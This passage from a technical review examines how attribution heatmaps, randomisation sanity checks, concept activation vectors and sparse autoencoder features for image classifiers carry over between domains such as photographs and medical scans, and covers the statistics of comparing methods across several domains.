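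Real domains also differ in how much objects and backgrounds vary. In dSprites, for instance, the background never varies. But the test images were pure noise and the networks were tiny, so we can't use the table to predict what a transformer trained on dSprites would do.

### One classifier, three kinds of map

Schaffer and colleagues also proved that the best possible classifier can have any of the three kinds of map. Their theorem concerns a one-dimensional "image" with $N$ positions, one of which contains an object. Each position $n$ provides a positive amount of evidence $e_n$ for a class. In the best possible classifier, the class score is the logarithm of the total evidence $v=\sum_n e_n$, plus a constant omitted here.

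A transformer with one attention layer can compute this score. The class token starts with no evidence. The attention layer adds up the evidence from all positions, multiplies the sum by a number $\alpha$ and adds the result to every token. The class token then contains $\alpha v$, while the token at position $n$ contains $e_n+\alpha v$, because it keeps its own evidence. The classification layer divides by $\alpha$ and takes the logarithm:

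$$\text{class token: }\ \ln\frac{\alpha v}{\alpha}=\ln v,\qquad \text{patch } n:\ \ln\Big(v+\frac{e_n}{\alpha}\Big)$$

The number $\alpha$ disappears from the class token's score but not from the patches' scores. Take an object with evidence 8 and two background positions with evidence 1 each, so that $v=10$:

| $\alpha$ | Class score | Object patch | Background patch | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
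| 1 | 2.30 | 2.89 | 2.40 | Aligned |
| −1 | 2.30 | 0.69 | 2.20 | Inverted |
| 1,000 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 | Unexplainable |

The theorem covers every positive $\alpha$ and every $\alpha$ of −1 or less, but not values between −1 and 0, where the logarithm of a patch may not exist. On average over images, a positive $\alpha$ gives an aligned map and a negative $\alpha$ gives an inverted one. The difference between object and background shrinks towards zero as $\alpha$ moves far from 0 in either direction. Changing $\alpha$ doesn't change the class scores for any image, so the training loss doesn't favour one value over another. Neither accuracy nor training loss can therefore be used to tell which kind of map a network will have.

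Schaffer and colleagues left gradient-based methods to future work. For the toy network, however, the theorem implies that the gradient of the class score does not depend on $\alpha$, because the score is the same function of the image for every $\alpha$. Integrated Gradients, occlusion, LIME and Shapley values also depend only on that function, so they would not change either if their settings stayed the same. Methods that use a network's internal values, such as Grad-CAM and LRP, have no such guarantee in general.

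The two freedoms affect different methods. Gairola and colleagues describe networks with equal probabilities but different raw scores, which can make even a plain gradient misleading. In the theorem, the raw scores are equal too, and only methods that use the network's internals can give different results. Real networks such as ViT-B/16 and CLIP-B/16 compute different functions, so the study of patch decoding alone can't explain why Kowsar and colleagues found that gradient methods ranked differently on their ViT and CLIP networks.

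### Randomisation tests depend on the task

A basic requirement for an attribution method is that its heatmaps change when the network changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of this. One is the random-weights test that Arun and colleagues later used on chest X-rays. The other compares the heatmaps of a network trained on the real labels with those of a network trained on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of them.

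Adebayo and colleagues ran the tests on a large CNN for ImageNet and on small networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed when random weights replaced the trained ones. These maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the maps kept the sign of the attribution values. Maps of absolute values still looked like the original bird after several blocks of layers were randomised, but with signed values, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately.

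These results gave guided backpropagation a bad reputation, but Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of tasks may have caused the results. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network may respond mainly to the digit, as a trained network should. Similar maps would then be correct for both networks.

In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which pictures the test uses. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average over tasks. If $S(x;M_t)$ is the heatmap of a network trained on task $t$ and $S(x;M')$ that of a random network, the effect of training on the map is

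$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\,P(t\mid x)$$

where $P(t\mid x)$ is the probability that picture $x$ comes from task $t$. The original test covers only everyday tasks such as naming the digit.

The researchers then designed tasks in which a trained network should look somewhere else:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion.
- They added a rectangle or a circle to some digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the addition.
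- They joined two small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only one of the two determined the label.

Guided backpropagation now passed. For the espresso and the baboon, the random network's map highlighted both pictures, while the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso. The evidence is example maps that the researchers compared by eye, and they tested only guided backpropagation and the plain gradient. But a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never responds to what the network has learned.

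The original failure still matters for anyone working with images like those in MNIST. If a trained and an untrained network produce the same map, that map cannot help find a fault in the trained one, even if the map is correct. But the result does not carry over to other tasks. This dependence on the task may also explain why XRAI passed the random-weights test on MNIST but failed it on chest X-rays.

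*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) raises two further objections. First, the test gives higher scores to maps that change more, so a method that returns random numbers scores very well. Second, researchers usually randomise the layers nearest the output first, while the early layers are still trained. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no later layer can respond to it, whether its weights are trained or random. A faithful map should therefore leave the lake dark in both cases and will keep some similarity to the original, which lowers its score.

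Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and LRP did poorly on the random-weights test but clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients in tests that covered parts of the image. Most of these researchers had helped invent LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome, but the argument about noise does not depend on their experiments. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two repairs to the random-weights test, one that averages out the noise in the maps and another that avoids measuring the similarity between them.

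### A design that separates the causes

To separate the effect of the images from that of the network, researchers can test every method on every type of network in every domain. Suppose that a study compares two methods, A and B, using a CNN on photographs and a transformer on scans. A wins by 0.10 on the photographs and loses by 0.06 on the scans. The two missing combinations show why:

| A's lead over B | CNN, photographs | Transformer, photographs | CNN, scans | Transformer, scans |
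|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the network is responsible | +0.10 | −0.05 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| If the images are responsible | +0.10 | +0.11 | −0.07 | −0.06 |

One explanation method might do worse than another only when the model is a transformer and the images are scans, in which case neither the model nor the images alone would explain the result.

*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) applies similar reasoning to text classifiers. It runs several attribution methods on ten copies of a network, each fine-tuned from a different seed. If the network were the only source of a bias towards, say, common words, every method should show that bias when run on the same copy, so a bias that appears with only one method probably comes from that method.

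Model copies trained from different seeds also show how stable a ranking could be at best. Suppose two copies trained on the same scans give rankings with a correlation of 0.6. A correlation of 0.5 between the rankings for photographs and scans would then look low but be nearly as high as one could expect. If the two copies' rankings had a correlation of 0.95 instead, 0.5 would be a real drop in agreement between photographs and scans.

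The seed's effect depends on what researchers calculate from the heatmaps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into regions and compares how different networks' heatmaps rank those regions. Individual heatmaps can vary from seed to seed, but two of the paper's three correlation measures were highly stable across seeds, and the third was slightly less stable.

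Matching accuracy takes some care because the number of classes differs. An accuracy of 90 per cent is excellent among 1,000 classes but less impressive between two, where guessing already gets half right. A simple correction is

$$\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{chance}}{1-\text{chance}}$$

which gives 0.90 in the first case and 0.80 in the second. Researchers can train on fewer examples in the easier domain until the corrected values agree. Testing only correctly classified pictures is cheaper, but in a hard domain it leaves mostly the easy ones.

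Networks for different domains have different weights, even when their design and accuracy are the same. One remedy is to train a single network on both photographs and scans, so that both tests use the same weights. That network may still use different parts for photographs and scans, just as DINOv2-L/14 treated animals and other things differently.

### How many domains are enough?

Testing 50,000 photographs instead of 500 makes the result for photographs more precise but adds no information about scans. In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) makes this point about comparing learning algorithms. For a claim about datasets in general, the sample size is the number of datasets, not the number of images in them. Likewise, for a claim about attribution methods across domains, the sample size is the number of domains.

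The simplest test counts wins. If two methods are equally good and the domains are independent, each method has an even chance of winning in each domain. The probability that one particular method wins in all $n$ domains is

$$P=\left(\tfrac12\right)^n$$

which is 1/8 for three domains and 1/32 for five. Five straight wins therefore meet the usual 5 per cent standard, but only if the researchers predicted the winner. If either method could have won, the probability doubles to 1/16, and they need six domains.

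Choosing which pair of methods to compare after seeing the results is worse. Eleven methods form 55 pairs. If the rankings were random, each pair would have a 1 in 4 chance of coming out in the same order in all three domains, so about 14 pairs would look consistent by chance. With five domains, three or four still would.

A study with few domains can also miss real differences. A method that is better in 80 per cent of domains wins all of five only about 33 per cent of the time ($0.8^5\approx0.33$). With 20 domains, 15 wins would be convincing, because two equally good methods would give one of them at least that many only about 2 per cent of the time. The better method would reach 15 wins in about 80 per cent of such studies.

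Demšar generally prefers the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which also accounts for the sizes of the differences, but with five domains its smallest possible probability is also 1/32. He warns against averaging scores over unrelated domains, because the scores may not be comparable and one very good result can hide several poor ones. *The Benchmark Lottery* shows a related problem for networks, whose ranking depends on which tasks are averaged.

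Researchers often run a separate significance test in each dataset and count the significant wins. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, show why this count can be too high. With ten independent datasets and no real differences, the chance of at least one false win at the 5 per cent level is $1-0.95^{10}\approx40$ per cent. To support the claim that a method is better in at least $u$ of $N$ datasets, they recommend a stricter calculation when the datasets may be related. It sorts the probabilities from smallest to largest and uses

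$$p^{u/N}=(N-u+1)\,p_{(u)}$$

where $p_{(u)}$ is the $u$-th smallest. Suppose that five datasets give 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.4. Four of these are below 0.05, but the formula gives 0.036 for $u=3$ and 0.06 for $u=4$, so the data support only three wins. This answers a narrower question than Demšar's, since it concerns the five datasets tested and not new ones.

The win count and the 1/32 figure are valid only if the domains are independent, and ten datasets from one collection are not. The MedMNIST datasets share a format and a preparation process, and three of them show the same CT scans of organs, sliced in three directions. A method that does poorly on one of these datasets will probably do poorly on the others.

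Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, show that positive correlation between tasks makes an average less certain than it would be if the tasks were independent. If all $n$ results vary equally and each pair has correlation $\rho$, they are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

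independent results. Ten datasets with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8. Starting every network from the same pretrained weights may add to the correlation, because any oddity in those weights can recur in every domain.

Longjohn and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of VTAB scores by repeatedly resampling the test images. They note that this leaves out variation from training, which is reasonable for comparing networks that are already trained. A claim about an attribution method has to account for that variation, which requires new training runs.

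VTAB's 19 tasks also come from only 16 sources of images, because CLEVR, dSprites and SmallNORB each supply two tasks. The sources are divided into three groups: seven natural, four specialised and five structured. The natural and structured groups each have enough sources for five straight wins, but the specialised group allows only four, which would happen by chance with probability 1/16. Two of the four specialised sources contain pictures of land from above, so their results may not be independent, and the true probability may be higher than 1/16.

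A study with five independent domains in each of the three groups, three types of network and three seeds would require training 135 networks. That is a lot of work, but Hooker and colleagues trained about 2,700 for their study of ROAR.

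## Do concepts and internal features carry over better?

A heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is. If it highlights a zebra's flank, the network may have used the stripes, the colour or the outline. Concept-based explanations describe predictions in words, such as "striped" or "wheel". Another approach starts from the network's own features, which are patterns of internal activity that ideally each respond to one kind of thing, and names them afterwards.

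To look for a known concept such as stripes, researchers use a probe dataset, a collection of images labelled with the concepts they contain. They run the images through the trained network, record the activations $h$ of one layer, and train a linear classifier on those activations to separate images with stripes from images without. The classifier learns a direction $v$, called a concept activation vector, and $v^\top h$ estimates how strongly the concept is present in a new image. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that such classifiers need carefully chosen data and detect correlations, which may play no part in the network's prediction.

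A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small extra network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers $f$, most of them zero for any one image, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_E h),\qquad \hat h=W_D f,\qquad \text{loss}=\|\hat h-h\|^2+\lambda\sum_k f_k$$

The second part of the loss keeps the list sparse. Each entry of $f$ is a feature, and people name it by looking at the images that activate it most.

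Concepts might generalise better than heatmaps because a word has no grid size and needs no fill value. "Round" can describe a wheel, a cell nucleus or an oil tank seen from above. But a vocabulary drawn from photographs may not describe the evidence in a tissue slide, which could be how crowded the nuclei are. Naming concepts or internal features also requires a set of images.

### One network, two sets of photographs

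Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much that set of images matters. They explained the same ResNet-18, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, with two probe datasets: 19,733 photographs from ADE20k and 10,103 from Pascal. If the explanations depended only on the network, the two sets of explanations should have been nearly the same.

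Explanations of the same network differed greatly depending on whether the concepts came from ADE20k or Pascal. One method predicts the network's output from the concepts in each picture. It explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but by plaything and road with Pascal. Another method names individual neurons after the concepts that activate them. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different names from the two datasets. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. A neuron can respond to both concepts, but Ramaswamy and colleagues report that the other dataset's concept usually scored too low to count as a match.

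They also computed concept activation vectors for 32 concepts on each dataset. The two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. This may overstate the difference, because vectors with low cosine similarity can still sort pictures in almost the same order. For example, $(1,3,0)$ and $(1,0,3)$ do so if only the first coordinate varies much between pictures, although their cosine similarity is $1/10$. The neuron names are better evidence because the neuron stays fixed and only the pictures change.

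Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset similar to the network's training data. For a network trained on tissue slides, that means labelled tissue slides, which again requires experts. In their tests, the finding that a neuron detects horses did not generalise from one set of photographs to another.

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes drawing many random samples from the probe dataset, naming the neuron again on each, and reporting how often each name comes up. This reveals names that depend on a few images that happen to be in the dataset. It can't reveal that the dataset is missing a concept, such as pool tables, because every sample will be missing it too.

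### Is the concept in the picture?

*Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) checked concepts against labelled photographs of 200 bird species. Its classifier uses concept activation vectors to compute a value $u_j$ for each of 112 concepts, such as "white throat". A final layer multiplies these values by weights $\theta_{jk}$ to score species $k$, so concept $j$ contributes $\theta_{jk}u_j$ to that score.

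Even when the classifier identified the species correctly, the concept ranked most important was present in the bird only 55 per cent of the time. For an American redstart, which has a black throat, the top concept was "white throat". Aysel and colleagues count this as an error, but the classifier may be using the concept's absence correctly. If the value for "white throat" and its weight for redstarts are both negative, their product is positive, so the absence counts as evidence for a redstart. When the researchers ranked concepts by $u_j$ alone, the top concept was present 85 per cent of the time, which fits this reading. Printing "no white throat" would have avoided the confusion.

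The results of the location test are harder to explain away. For each concept tied to a body part, Aysel and colleagues made a heatmap from the concept vector and checked whether the centre of the part fell inside the map's most active region. The chance column shows the score expected if that region were placed at random.

| Size of the region | Expected by chance | Top concept |
|---|---|---|
| 1/12 of the picture | 8.3% | 13.3% |
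| 1/4 of the picture | 25% | 33.4% |
| 1/2 of the picture | 50% | 59.0% |

The maps beat chance by five to nine percentage points, and a region fixed at the centre of the image might do as well. A map for "grey leg" covered the whole bird. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes a likely cause, which is that a probe can classify accurately even when it has learned something that merely accompanies the concept. These results concern the quality of the maps, which is poor even on ordinary photographs, before any change of domain.

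### How much of the output do concepts reproduce?

An explanation could name concepts that are present and still leave out most of what the network computed. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, measure this by trying to rebuild the network's output from the explanation. If $P_k(h)$ is the amount of concept $k$ in an image and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its stated importance for class $i$, the rebuilt class score is

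$$\hat y_i=\sum_k\alpha_{i,k}\,P_k(h)$$

The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and rebuilt scores, after both are converted into probabilities. If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the explanation gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the error is 0.2.

Earlier researchers rebuilt the output with more complicated methods, which can hide a bad explanation. Kumar and Ahuja showed this with explanations they had deliberately spoiled. One older measure gave a perfect score even when the concept importances were random numbers, because it never used them. Another scored an explanation made entirely of random numbers as more faithful than the network's own final layer. Only the new measure's scores got steadily worse as the explanation became more random.

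They then compared seven methods that discover concepts without labels, allowing five concepts per class. The object classifier was a ResNet-50, and the face classifier was a MobileNetV2, a small CNN. Lower errors are better.

| Method | Probability error, objects | Same top class, objects | Score error, objects | Score error, face attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% | 1.04 | 3.16 |
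| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% | 1.97 | Not tested |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% | 2.60 | 2.83 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% | 3.33 | 5.55 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% | 3.19 | 6.87 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% | 3.28 | 7.75 |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% | 3.40 | 6.77 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Even the best one puts about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. Agreement on the top class is too weak a test, because ICE's top class nearly always matches the network's even though most of its probabilities are wrong.

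The table also allows a rough test of whether the methods' ranking carries over from objects to faces. Sparse autoencoders rank first on objects, but MCD ranks first on faces. Across the six methods tested on both, the two score-error columns have a rank correlation of 0.49, which is too low to mean much with so few methods. The two tests also used different networks, not just different images.

One explanation Kumar and Ahuja offer for the large errors is that most of the methods learn the concepts for each class from pictures of that class alone. Concepts learned from pictures of cats then describe a picture of an aeroplane badly, although both are photographs from the same collection. The same problem applies to new domains, and switching from photographs to X-rays would be a much bigger change than switching from cats to aeroplanes.

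### Features learned on photographs, used elsewhere

Sparse autoencoders learn one set of features for all classes, so researchers can train them on one dataset and apply them unchanged to another. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained one on CLIP activations from ImageNet photographs. The autoencoder turns the 768 numbers for each image patch into 49,152 features. They then applied it to 11 datasets, including ImageNet.

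According to Lim and colleagues, a feature responds to the same thing in a new dataset if that thing occurs there. A "Christmas" feature activated on Christmas objects in several datasets. A feature for hockey or skating activated on a hockey game in the background of a food photograph, but on flowers and pets it activated only weakly, and the pictures that activated it most had no clear connection. Low activation is a useful warning that a feature has no counterpart in the new images. But the evidence is mostly example pictures, and the researchers did not count how many features keep their meaning.

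Their numbers come from a different experiment. They adapted CLIP to each dataset by training a few extra tokens and leaving its weights alone, then compared the most active features for each class before and after. These are averages for the classes used in the adaptation:

| Dataset | Prominent before and after | Prominent only after |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 11.05 | 0.12 |
| Pets | 11.11 | 0.24 |
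| DTD (textures) | 8.85 | 1.68 |
| EuroSAT (satellite) | 6.90 | 4.10 |

On most datasets, the adapted network used the features it already had and linked them to the classes differently. The clear exception is EuroSAT, the only one of the 11 datasets captured with specialist equipment. DTD departs from the pattern second most, although it consists of photographs, so evidence spread over the whole picture may matter as well as the type of camera. None of the 11 datasets contains rendered scenes or asks for a count or a distance.

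*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) trains a classifier on sparse features of ImageNet photographs and tests it on new photographs, pencil sketches and artistic renditions of the same classes. It reports that the features generalise. This suggests that features for recognising objects transfer, but a sketch of a dog still has a dog's outline. The result therefore does not show whether the features would transfer to tissue slides, which share no objects with ImageNet.

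Even between two sets of photographs, the ranking of methods can stay the same while the quality of their features changes. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) compared a standard sparse autoencoder with two modified versions on ImageNet and Open Images, scoring each feature by how similar the images that activate it are. The same modified version had the highest average score in all 18 combinations of network, dataset and sparsity level. However, for one network, the standard version's average was 0.346 on ImageNet and only 0.189 on Open Images.

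### Can a general network describe a scan?

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained sparse autoencoders on two networks' activations for CT and MRI scans from a collection of 909,873 images. DINOv3, a general-purpose network, had clearer features than BiomedParse, which was trained on biomedical images.

The researchers scored each feature by how consistently the ten images that activate it most show the same few organs. Depending on the autoencoder's settings, the best features scored 0.356 to 0.714 for DINOv3, 0.036 to 0.394 for BiomedParse, and 0.038 to 0.202 for an untrained network. In a second test, a language model that accepts images described each feature, and a separate copy of the model had to pick the right description out of five. It succeeded for 83 of 100 DINOv3 features and 70 of 100 BiomedParse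 features, where guessing would give 20. The wrong options came from the same network's other features, so the test was easier for a network with more varied features.

DINOv3 therefore contains information about organs that an autoencoder can separate into nameable features. But Wesp and colleagues trained the autoencoders on scans, so the study does not show that a feature found on photographs keeps its meaning on scans. The scans also show normal anatomy, and a feature for "liver" is much easier to name than one for an early tumour. As a counterexample from pathology, *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) cites work that linked sparse features of a pathology network to cell counts and found no such features in a network for natural images.

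Similarity between whole representations can't show whether concepts and internal features carry over between image types. *The Cross-Architecture Substrate* (2026) compared the geometry of vision networks' activations across photographs, CT slices, satellite pictures and microscopy. Photographs and microscopy were the least similar pair (0.430), and satellite pictures and CT slices were the most similar (0.759). The paper explicitly makes no claim about transfer from these results.

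Some features may not reappear when an autoencoder is retrained on the same images. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) matched features between autoencoders trained from different random seeds on DINOv2 and tested whether removing the matched features had the same effect. It did for a larger share of pairs in layer 11 than in layer 6. As with heatmaps, this variation between training runs limits how much agreement one can expect between domains.

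### Putting features back into the heatmap

*Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Šula, 2026), a thesis at TU Wien, uses sparse features to correct a heatmap. Šula starts with TransMM, which weights a transformer's attention by gradients. For each patch, Šula multiplies every feature's activation by that feature's effect on the class score and adds up the products. Patches with high totals then get more weight in the attention maps, and those with low totals get less.

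The tests use a fine-tuned ViT-B/16 for both chest X-rays and endoscopy pictures, and a CLIP ViT-B/32 for ImageNet photographs. Faithfulness correlation compares the attribution of random sets of 20 patches with the effect of removing them. In the control, Šula shuffled the links between the features and their directions in the network.

| Images | Score | TransMM | With features | With shuffled features |
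|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | SaCo | 0.459 | 0.507 | 0.434 |
| Chest X-rays | Faithfulness correlation | 0.309 | 0.442 | 0.319 |
| Endoscopy | SaCo | 0.504 | 0.656 | 0.567 |
| Endoscopy | Faithfulness correlation | 0.479 | 0.525 | 0.480 |
| ImageNet | SaCo | 0.250 | 0.337 | 0.242 |
| ImageNet | Faithfulness correlation | 0.314 | 0.358 | 0.250 |

A third score, based on deleting patches in order, also improved on all three datasets, though not significantly on endoscopy. The corrected version therefore beats the original on all three, which is rank transfer between two methods. Šula trained new autoencoders for each medical dataset and chose the layers and settings separately for all three datasets, so the procedure carried over but the features did not. The networks also differ, so the size of the gains can't be compared across domains.

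Šula attributes the improvement to the meaning of the features. The method's own formula suggests something simpler. If $g$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to a patch's activations $h$, the patch's total is

$$\sum_k (W_D^\top g)_k\,f_k=g^\top W_D f=g^\top\hat h\approx g^\top h$$

The individual features drop out of the sum, leaving gradient times activation, the hidden-layer version of gradient times input, which needs no autoencoder. Shuffling breaks this identity, so the control would do worse even if no feature had a meaning a person could name. The thesis tests activations alone and gradients alone but not their product. Testing the product would show whether the autoencoder adds anything.
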